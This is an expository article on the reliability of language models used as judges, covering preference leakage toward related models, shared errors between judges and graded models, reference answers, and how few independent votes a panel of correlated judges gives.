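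Three annotators compared the students' answers on 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the annotators' majority choices, Gemini favoured its own students the most, followed by GPT-4o and then LLaMA. With 100 questions, a win rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so this ranking of the judges is tentative.

Li and colleagues tested the role of style more directly by having Qwen-3-8B rewrite the answers to remove one feature at a time while keeping the content. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available:

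| Answers | GPT and Gemini | LLaMA and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% |

This is the best evidence in the paper that surface features cause part of the bias. It would be stronger if people had checked that the rewritten answers were still equally good, since Qwen may also have removed real differences in quality. More than half of the original score remains in every case. The remainder could come from style that the rewriting missed, or from content that one judge scores higher than the other does.

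The judges seem to favour their own students' answers without recognising them. When asked to identify those answers, they were right between 30% and 53% of the time, no better than guessing. A small text classifier trained for the purpose identified which of the three students wrote each answer with 82.4% accuracy, against 33% for guessing. The students' answers therefore differ in detectable ways, and a judge may respond to those differences without being able to identify the student.

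### Remedies

Li and colleagues compared remedies using pairs of answers with human labels and a measure called error bias. They first calculated how often the judge chose the target model's answer among pairs where people preferred the other one. They then subtracted how often the judge chose the other answer among pairs where people preferred the target model's. A score of zero means the judge's mistakes favour neither side.

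The starting value was 17.8. Telling the judge to be impartial raised it slightly, to 18.3, and paraphrasing raised it to 18.7. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 15.6. Subtracting one overall estimate of the bias made it worse, raising it to 20.7, but estimating the bias separately, using similar examples, lowered it to 7.3.

This test may not measure preference leakage. According to the paper's appendix, each pair has one answer from GPT-4, the target, and one from a student such as Vicuna. If so, a positive value shows that the judge overrates GPT-4 relative to its students, which is the opposite of favouring them.

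A simpler remedy is to choose a judge unrelated to the model that wrote the training data, but evaluators often check only whether the judge is related to the graded model. *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models with a panel of judges, excludes judges from the same vendor as the graded model. That rule would still let GPT-4o judge a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of small models that run on phones and similar devices, excludes judges from the family of either the graded model or the model that wrote its training data.

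The same precaution applies when a model supplies scores instead of text. In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained systems to rank children's stories by cultural relevance. One judge provided the training scores, and a judge from another family did the final evaluation. They call this set-up "leakage-free", but that is too strong because models from different families may have learned from the same third model.

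### Evidence from 2026 and from released models

DeShong and colleagues looked for preference leakage with newer models. They trained two student models on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 dental-coaching examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured students trained on a related model's output, its scores should have risen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the training set grew. Of the 14 comparisons, covering seven measures for each student, three moved significantly in that direction and six in the opposite direction, and no measure moved as predicted for both students.

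The effect did not appear here, but that is not strong evidence against it. Even the smallest training set consisted entirely of Claude's text, so 1,000 examples may have been enough to pass on Claude's style. The judge and the writer were also different models from the same family, and Li and colleagues found much lower scores for such pairs.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) supports the step from writer to student. Its researchers gave pairs of teacher models opposing leanings on matters of opinion, then trained students only on the teachers' answers to tasks such as multiple-choice questions. On average, the students still took on their teachers' leanings. The experiment included no judge that favoured related students, so it didn't test the last step.

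Public leaderboards provide only weak evidence of this bias. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge, with LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where people vote. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, which is a small difference in a list of 41 models. The leaderboards also use different questions, which could explain the difference.

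### A judge trained on a third model's outputs

Suppose one company trains a judge on GPT-4's verdicts and another trains a chatbot on GPT-4's answers. Neither company made GPT-4, so checking who made the judge and the chatbot would reveal no connection. Li and colleagues' definition covers this case because the judge inherits from the writer, GPT-4. Their inheritance experiment tested only the reverse case, in which the writer had learned from the judge.

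Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B as a judge on verdicts and explanations from either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both versions compared deliberately flawed answers by GPT-4 with better answers by other models. The judge trained on GPT-4's output picked the better answer 18.2% of the time with one training set and 25.3% with another. The judge trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's output did so 26.9% and 31.4% of the time, respectively.

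Both judges did badly, probably because the flawed answers were designed to mislead, so only the difference of six to nine points between them is evidence of a bias towards the teacher. A general lack of skill is unlikely to explain that difference, because the judge taught by GPT-4 did better on ordinary comparisons. A gap of five to seven points remained when the researchers kept only the examples on which both teachers gave the same verdict, so the teacher's explanations also seem to pass on some of the bias. But the flawed answers came from GPT-4, so whether such a judge also favours GPT-4's students is still untested.

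### When the training data are undisclosed

An evaluator can't rule out preference leakage without knowing where the training data for both the judge and the graded model came from, and developers often don't share this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, found that training data was among the topics they were most opaque about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the later edition added companies and changed some of the criteria.

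European law now requires some disclosure of training data. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a provider must name any model on the market that it used to generate training data. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, a general description is enough. The Commission's *General FAQ* says enforcement starts in August 2026, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers don't have to publish the exact mix of data. A summary can therefore show that a judge and a graded model learned from the same source, but not whether that source supplied 1% or 70% of the text, which affects how much leakage to expect.

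Researchers can also look for signs of a shared source in the models' outputs. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) tests such methods on student models whose teacher is known, including six released models that DeepSeek trained on outputs from its R1 model. It concentrates on the simplest case, a single teacher in the final stage of training, and warns that a model's true origin is often ambiguous because model lineages are so entangled. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looks instead for pairs of models that make the same mistakes unusually often. This can reveal a connection between two models, but not whether training data caused it.

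## Mistakes that judge and graded model share

A judge can pass a wrong answer without favouring the model that wrote it. If the judge and the graded model have both wrongly learned that Sydney is Australia's capital, the judge will pass "Sydney" from any model that gives it. Unlike favouritism, which depends on who wrote an answer or how it reads, a shared mistake depends only on what the answer claims. Rewriting answers to hide their style reduced preference leakage in Li and colleagues' experiment, but it would leave a shared mistake in place.

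Suppose a judge answers 100 multiple-choice questions itself and passes every answer that matches its own. The judge gets 80 right. The graded model gets 60 right, all of them among the judge's 80. Both are wrong on 20 questions, and on 60% of those they choose the same wrong option. The table shows the result, and what happens if the two accuracies are swapped:

| | Judge 80 right, model 60 right | Judge 60 right, model 80 right |
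|---|---|---|
| Both right (passed) | 60 | 60 |
| Only the judge right (failed) | 20 | 0 |
| Only the model right (failed) | 0 | 20 |
| Both wrong, same answer (passed) | 12 | 12 |
| Both wrong, different answers (failed) | 8 | 8 |
| Judge's score for the model | 72 | 72 |
| Error in the score | +12 | −8 |

The error in the score is the number of wrong answers the judge and the graded model share, minus the number of right answers only the graded model has. A judge whose accuracy falls between that of two graded models therefore makes them look more alike than they are. Under the same assumptions, a judge with 70 right answers would give the weaker model 78 and the stronger one 82, so a true gap of 20 points would appear as 4.

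The direction of the error also depends on how much the judge's right answers overlap with the graded model's. If they overlapped only by chance, the judge with 80 right answers would pass 48 of the weaker model's 60 right answers and about 5 of its wrong ones. The model would then score 53, below its true score of 60.

A real judge reads the answer before deciding, so it may notice a mistake it would have made itself. It may also accept a mistake it would not have made, as GPT-4 did with the wrong sum in the MT-Bench example.

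### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. It uses 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, pairs of models agreed on 60% of their joint errors, compared with one third expected by chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they agreed on 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

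When two models both answered a question wrongly, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more often, especially on Helm. In the paper's regression, two Helm models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of joint errors, rising to about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds only about 5 points.

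Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. They both missed roughly 3,100 questions, about 22% of the total, and their answers differed on only about four of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Such a close match can't be chance, so the models probably have a common origin, unless the leaderboard's data contain an error. An evaluator who chose one to judge the other because they came from different companies would have gained almost no independence.

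Kim and colleagues then took the most accurate Helm model from each company and used its answers as the answer key. Each of these judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The judges in this test never saw the answers they were grading, so favouritism can't explain the inflation, though the researchers relate the same-company result to self-preference. Anyone measuring family preference from verdicts alone could easily mistake this inflation for bias.

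### A measure of similarity

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity measure called CAPA, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A = average over questions of the sum over options of p₁(o) × p₂(o)

C = r₁ × r₂ + (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × average over questions of 1 / (n − 1)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give to option o, so A is how often they would agree if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. A model gives the correct option an average probability of r, and there are n options.

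Each term has a purpose:

- Multiplying the probabilities option by option counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. An older measure, error consistency, compares only right and wrong, so it treats two models that are always wrong in different ways as identical.
- Using probabilities instead of final choices keeps a 51–49 split close to a 49–51 split, although the two models' top choices differ.
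- The first part of C is the agreement expected because both models are right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of questions.
- The second part is chance agreement on a wrong option. It spreads wrong answers evenly, because option B in one question has nothing to do with option B in the next.
- Subtracting C and dividing by 1 − C corrects for chance, as in Cohen's kappa.

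In the example with 100 questions, if each question has four options and both models are fully confident, A is 0.72 and C is 0.48 + 0.08/3, or about 0.507. CAPA is then about 0.43. A is also the score that the judge gave the model, so when a judge grades answers by comparing them with its own, the similarity measure is partly calculated from the score.

To test real judges, Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions both as multiple choice and in free text. Nine open-weight judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B marked as right 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%, so the judge ranked them in the opposite order.

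Judges' scores for models had an average correlation of 0.84 with the models' similarity to the judges, partly because accurate models tend to be more similar to them. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Similarity therefore explains about 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy leaves unexplained.

Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias" and compare it to recruiters' preference for candidates like themselves. But CAPA also rises when two models know the same things, and a judge that recognises more of a model's right answers should give it a higher score. The correlation between CAPA and judge scores can reflect shared mistakes, shared knowledge or a preference for familiar text, and this experiment doesn't separate them. The researchers also say they haven't established causation, which would require making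 a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

### Whether mistakes converge as models improve

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. If the trend continued, judges would increasingly miss the mistakes the best models make.

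Flawed answer keys could produce some of this trend. Suppose that 5 of 100 questions have a wrong key and that two models give the correct answer to all five. The benchmark counts these as five shared errors on which the models agree. If both models also get 35 other questions wrong and pick the same wrong answer on a third of them by chance, they agree on 42% of their shared errors. For two better models that both get only five other questions wrong, the figure is 67%, though in both pairs the real errors match only by chance. Tempting wrong options could have a similar effect, because most of the questions that strong models get wrong contain one.

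The models in both 2025 studies date from 2024 or earlier. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used programs instead of judges to grade them. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. It was only slightly higher within a family (0.53 and 0.40) than across families (0.46 and 0.38). On about 3% of questions, all 15 models failed, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

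Kuai and colleagues looked for shared errors that difficult questions and tempting wrong options don't explain. For each pair among 18 models, they used the other 16 to estimate how hard each question was and how attractive each wrong option was. They still found more shared errors than expected, including among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The more excess errors a judge shared with a model, the smaller the proportion of that model's passed answers that were correct, with a correlation of about 0.51 on MMLU-Pro and 0.45 on mathematics. Simple agreement on wrong answers did not predict this proportion. The graded model's accuracy may explain part of the correlation, because a weaker model has more errors to share, and a smaller proportion of its passed answers will be correct even under an unbiased judge.

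Recent models from different companies therefore still share many errors. It is less clear whether they share more than the 2024 models did, because Chen and Kuai and colleagues used different measures from the earlier studies.

### Whether a judge from another family helps

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

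shared misses = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If a judge and the model it grades each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving one model's error rate reduces it to 6.3%.

Those two values of ρ are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found within and across families. They used simple classifiers to read a verdict from the activations of each of 15 open-weight models. Choosing a model from another family reduced shared misses only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier, shared misses rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A judge from another family may still be worth using to avoid favouritism, but a more accurate judge is likely to reduce shared mistakes more.

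### Judges of a different technical kind

A judge that works differently might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests this with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. It compares them with three inexpensive language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on items that people had rated.

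The three language models' verdicts were compared with each decision model's 12 most confident errors in each of seven datasets with ordered rating scales. The language models repeated Jev's wrong rating in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. The expected share was 50.3%, based on how often they gave that rating to other items with the same criterion and human label. For the Decider, the share was 86.5%, against an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's errors almost as often.

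Many of these "errors" may reflect disputable labels. On datasets with several raters, people disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors, though selecting confident errors favors such items. The raters may also have followed conventions that the rubric didn't mention. On a set of learners' essays, 36.3% of the human labels were at level 4 or 5, but Jev and the language models each put at most 4.2% there. Across all of Jev's errors, the repeated share exceeded the expected share by 19 to 34 points on six datasets and by 9 points on the essays, so the effect is real but smaller than the 96% suggests.

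The judges' training may not be independent either. The Decider is fine-tuned from the language model Qwen3.8-27B, and its training code uses an OpenAI model to label some examples. The test therefore shows that a different output format doesn't ensure different mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about judges with unrelated training.

### Why models share mistakes

The difficulty of a question explains why models fail on it together, but not why they give the same wrong answer. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and Kuai and colleagues still found excess shared errors after adjusting for difficulty.

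A tempting wrong option explains more of the shared mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Models could also agree without sharing a belief if they tend to choose certain answer letters. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found such a pattern across 24 models, but it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it probably matters little for strong judges.

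Flawed labels can't account for all the errors that models share, but it is hard to find a test that excludes them. Forecasting avoids annotators' mistakes because events settle the answers, but surprising outcomes can make errors correlate even when the forecasters share no mistake. Two good forecasters who independently give an event a 70% chance will both be far off if it doesn't happen. This effect could account for some of the average correlation of 0.77 that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

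Shared training data is a plausible cause, since models that learn from much the same web text will meet the same misconceptions. Tieman and Markou (2026) provide indirect evidence in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They measured how similarly 38 models from 20 providers structured their answers to ordinary chat prompts, then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs with more similar chat answers also shared more wrong answers, beyond what the questions alone would produce. The association was modest, with an average correlation of 0.22 after controlling for accuracy and meaning, and 0.11 with a stronger control for meaning.

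Tieman and Markou suspect that the excess agreement comes from common training data, common architectures and training on other models' outputs, but they didn't test these causes. Their method may also miss the most widespread mistakes because, like Kuai and colleagues, they estimate expected agreement from the other models' answers. If every model repeats the same myth, the method treats their agreement as normal for that question, but a judge will still mark the myth correct.

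### When a reference answer removes the problem

A program that runs code or checks a numerical result has no learned errors in common with the graded model. If the check is sound, it rejects a wrong answer even when many models would give the same one. Giving the judge a correct reference answer offers similar protection, because the judge no longer has to produce the right answer itself.

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), giving judges the official solution to school and textbook questions reduced the average grading error for all five models tested. GPT-5.2's error fell from 13.1% of the available marks to 8.3%, and Claude's from 12.0% to 6.5%. Human markers differed from their majority mark by 5.1%. Giving the judges a deliberately false solution made them much less accurate.

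References can also prevent harm in training, where judges may share unjustified doubts as well as false beliefs. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with a judge's verdict as the reward. They made the judge strict to teach the models to hold back when unsure. One judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the model, Llama-3.1-8B, refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before training, though none of those questions had appeared in it. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model named 94% of them correctly.

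Using a judge from another lab would not have helped much. When one of four judges from different labs rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. If each judge independently rejected half of the right answers, that figure would be 50%. Giving the judge the reference answer reduced the refusals to zero, and training with the answer key left them at 2%. A more lenient judge without the reference also prevented the refusals, but it rewarded so many wrong answers that the model barely learned to abstain.

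A judge may ignore the reference when it contradicts the judge's own answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with false ones and told judges to grade by them. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the false reference was a random answer of the same type. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

In an ordinary evaluation, though, the reference is usually right and the judge's belief may be wrong. Lee and colleagues also found that when a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, it graded about as accurately with that reference as when given its own answer instead. This suggests that a correct reference can overcome many false beliefs, perhaps because they are weaker than true ones.

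Reference answers can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) finds that judges give low scores to correct answers that the references omit, and that averaging several judges can't remove an error they all make. Essays, safety assessments and research proposals usually have no reference answer. Evaluators then need human labels for each graded model, because the same judge can inflate one model's score and deflate another's.

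## How many independent votes a panel of judges gives

Human labels for every graded model are expensive, so many evaluators add more judges instead. The argument for a panel assumes that each judge is right more often than not and that the judges make their errors independently. If both assumptions hold, a majority vote is more reliable than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. The Marquis de Condorcet proved this for human juries in 1785. If independent judges are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a majority of three is right on 78% and a majority of nine on 90%.

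A majority vote is reliable only if the judges are right more often than not on each kind of item, not just on average. The lenient judges in Jain and colleagues' study were accurate overall, but a majority vote among them passed most of the invalid feedback. The premise that judges err independently is weaker, since models often make the same mistakes.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Cohere, makes the best-known case for panels. It compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) that cost less than a seventh as much to run. On three question-answering datasets, the panel's kappa with human labels was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, compared with 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 for GPT-4. The panel also beat its best member on two of the three datasets, but only by 0.014 and 0.004.

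Part of GPT-4's deficit came from the prompt. Its kappa on the first dataset rose from 0.627 to 0.725 when the prompt told it not to overthink. Using three judges from different companies also limited favouritism, because each judge was most generous to its own answers and the other two could outvote it.

### The formula for effective votes

Effective votes are the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel:

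effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

If k judges err independently, the variance of their average error is 1/k of a single judge's variance. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (k − 1) × φ, where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The panel's average is then as noisy as one from a smaller panel of k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) independent judges. This formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it for samples in which people resemble their neighbours.

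Nine judges with an average correlation of φ = 0.391 give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 effective votes. Five such judges already give 1.95. As the number of judges k grows, the count approaches 1/φ, so adding more judges with the same average correlation can't raise it above about 2.6.

### Nine judges and 100 human labels per item

The value of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 1,000 items in each of three datasets. In the main dataset, the models judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

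On average, the nine judges were right on 67.5% of the main dataset's items. A simulation in which they kept their error rates but erred independently, given each item's difficulty, predicted that their majority vote would be right on about 94% of items. The majority was actually right on 72.0%, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. All nine gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.98% expected under independence.

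The best judge clearly beat the panel on the other two datasets, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%, and on 1,000 RewardBench pairs, which are closer to ordinary judging, by 95.5% to 92.7%. Asking the judges to reason first reduced the effective number of votes on the main dataset from 2.18 to 1.94. Weighting each judge's vote by its accuracy didn't help much either. The best stable method of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the panel's shortfall from the result predicted for independent judges.

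### How much of the correlation is ambiguity

Many of these items have no clear answer. If the first sentence is "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" and the second is "A musician is performing for an audience", some people will say that the first implies the second, and others will say that it leaves open whether the second is true. A judge that picks the less popular reading is marked wrong, though several judges may pick that reading for good reasons.

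Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's "wrong" label.

Kohli also calculated effective votes for simulated human raters, drawing ten labels per item at random from the 100 on record. These raters are independent by construction, but ten of them yield only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. An ambiguous item makes every rater more likely to miss the official label, and the formula counts these shared misses as dependence.

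The simulated raters' 5.8 effective votes on the main dataset imply a correlation of about 0.08 between their errors, a fifth of the judges' 0.391. Ambiguity therefore explains some of the shared error but probably not most of it. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges gave only 2.67 effective votes.

### From correlation to accuracy, and repeated votes from one judge

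Effective votes measure the noise in an average, not the accuracy of a majority. Yang and colleagues use a formula that does predict accuracy. It gives each item its own probability q that a vote on it is right, and draws q from a beta distribution:

q ~ Beta(p × s, (1 − p) × s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the average accuracy and ρ is the correlation between the votes' errors. When ρ is high, the votes on most items are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so extra votes rarely change the result.

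Yang and colleagues tested the formula by sampling the same judge several times at a temperature of 0.7. On LLMBar, the correlation between a Qwen3 judge's repeated errors ranged from 0.944 to 0.972, depending on the model's size. At 0.944, five votes carry as much information as 1.05 independent ones. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. MiniMax judges had lower correlations, from 0.664 to 0.706. The formula's predictions of jury accuracy were off by a median of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for predictions that assumed independent votes. Juries of different models were also less accurate than predicted under independence.

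The formula fits Kohli's panel surprisingly well, even though the nine judges are different models. With an average accuracy of 67.5% and a correlation of 0.391, it predicts that the majority is right 71% of the time, that all nine judges are wrong on 47 items and that all nine are right on 288. Kohli found 72.0%, 51 and 290.

### A panel that beat every member

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, got a better result with about the same number of effective votes. At Amazon, they had judges check 12,726 computer-generated product descriptions. Each judge decided whether an attribute, such as the colour silver, was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine from the text. They used seven models with three prompts each, giving 21 judge configurations. The configurations' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. The majority was right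 on 95.2% of items, compared with 92.1% for the best configuration and 88.0% for the average one.

Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, but each family had only one model, so the 0.53 compares three prompts for the same model. Kohli compared different models from the same company and found correlations of about 0.44 for the two same-family pairs, only slightly higher than the 0.39 for the rest. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Using another model therefore adds more independence than rewording the prompt, but the company is a poor guide to which model to add. In the Amazon study, three prompts for one model gave an average accuracy of 89.9%, while one prompt for three models gave 91.8%.

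The reference labels favoured the panel. Scarinci and colleagues accepted 88.9% of the labels without review because the panel's majority had agreed with the label each description was generated to have. When both were wrong, the panel was still scored as correct, and a judge that correctly disagreed was scored as wrong. They estimate from an expert's check of 400 such labels that about 2.1% of all the labels are wrong in this way. The panel's lead would disappear only if the best judge had been right on at least about half of those items, where most of the votes were wrong. The lead is probably real, but it may be smaller than three points.

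*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) tests models that interpret images. Two annotators labelled 400 conversations without seeing the votes of the eleven judges. The judges' majority vote matched the annotators' final labels on 96.0% of conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge.

### Why the same number of effective votes can help or hurt

A majority of three is wrong whenever at least two judges are wrong. It beats its best member only if that happens on fewer items than the best member gets wrong. Two made-up panels show why effective votes can't settle this:

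| Out of 100 items | Panel X | Panel Y |
|---|---|---|
| Items each judge gets wrong | 10, 10 and 10 | 4, 12 and 12 |
| Exactly two judges wrong | 3 | 5 |
| All three judges wrong | 3 | 2 |
| Majority wrong | 6 | 7 |
| Average error correlation | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Effective votes | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Panel X is right on 94 items, four more than any of its members. Panel Y is right on 93, three fewer than its best member, because the two weaker judges share seven mistakes and outvote the stronger one on five of them. Both panels do better than their average member.

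Kohli's second dataset resembles Panel Y: one judge scored 84.2% and a majority vote scored 77.7%. In the Amazon study, the judges were more accurate, so wrong votes were more often in the minority. That study also had three possible labels, so wrong votes could split between two of them.

A panel's majority vote often seems to be less accurate than its best member. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible group of three from 20 to 30 models that answered questions instead of judging. The majority beat the best member in 9.95% of groups on MMLU-Pro, 4.68% on TruthfulQA and 0.61% on MuSiQue. In every group, at least one weaker model was right on some item that the best one missed, but it usually couldn't win the vote. Many of these groups combine strong and weak models in ways no evaluator would choose, so a sensible panel would probably beat its best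 member more often.

An evaluator needs human labels to know which judge is best. Without them, a panel still offers some protection against picking a bad one. In the Amazon study, single configurations ranged from 76.3% to 92.1% accuracy, and a random choice could fall anywhere in that range.

Adding more judges to a panel adds few independent votes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated Kohli's measurement with 32 judges and new samples from the same datasets, and got 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. When they instead compared the spread of the judges' votes on each item with the spread of human labels, the 32 judges were worth 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people. The count therefore depends on whether the evaluator wants the most common human label or the range of human opinion.

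Choosing the most accurate judges isn't always best either. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate and replaced at most two of them. The best replacements raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, even though the judges they replaced ranked in the top six and the new ones ranked 15th or lower. The strong judges had been making the same mistakes. But the researchers searched thousands of panels and measured the gain on the same items they used for the search, so some of it is probably luck.

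### A second judge that checks the first

Instead of voting, a second judge can read the first one's reasoning and then give the final verdict. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, expected this to work best with a checker from another family, which might not share the first judge's blind spots. They had Qwen2.5-72B answer multiple-choice questions that contained a misleading cue, such as a claim that most people or leading experts prefer a particular option. Five models from other families then checked its answers. Qwen's average accuracy across four kinds of cue was 77.6% without a checker:

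| Second model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy when checking Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| GLM-5 | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 84.6% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 60.5% |

Only GPT-4o clearly helped, and two of the checkers made the results much worse. With Kimi as the checker, accuracy was 60.5%, lower than if Kimi had always accepted Qwen's answer (77.6%) or ignored it (88.6%). Possible explanations include that Kimi often overturned correct answers or that the parser couldn't read some of its replies.

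Wang and colleagues suggest choosing a different checker for each kind of cue, which scored 88.4% on questions set aside for testing. This requires knowing which cue a prompt contains, and Kimi did about as well alone. An evaluator who can replace the judge should therefore test the second model alone before building a chain. The study also doesn't show that a checker from another family is better than one from the same family. Its only same-family chain had Qwen2.5-72B check a smaller Qwen model, so the first judge differed as well as the checker.

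Disagreement between two models can also flag verdicts for a person to review. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tests a method that has a second model read the first model's answer once, without generating any text, and measures how unexpected the wording is to the second model. This can reveal errors without human labels, but the second model must be more reliable than the first. With two models one percentage point apart in accuracy, the method ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

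### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

Judges that make the same mistakes agree with each other, so high agreement can be mistaken for evidence of accuracy. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed why pupils went wrong in 100 mathematics tutoring dialogues. Their kappas were 0.755 to 0.781 with each other but only 0.524 to 0.597 with the human consensus. The task was also hard for the two human raters, whose kappa was about 0.59 before they discussed their differences. The models therefore agreed with each other more than the people did.

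Mukherjee and colleagues compared all three kinds of agreement on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. Five judges and three people scored each answer, and the table gives the average correlation between two sets of scores:

| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the language acceptable? | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Does the answer contain hallucinations? | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
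| Does the answer meet the task's requirements? | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

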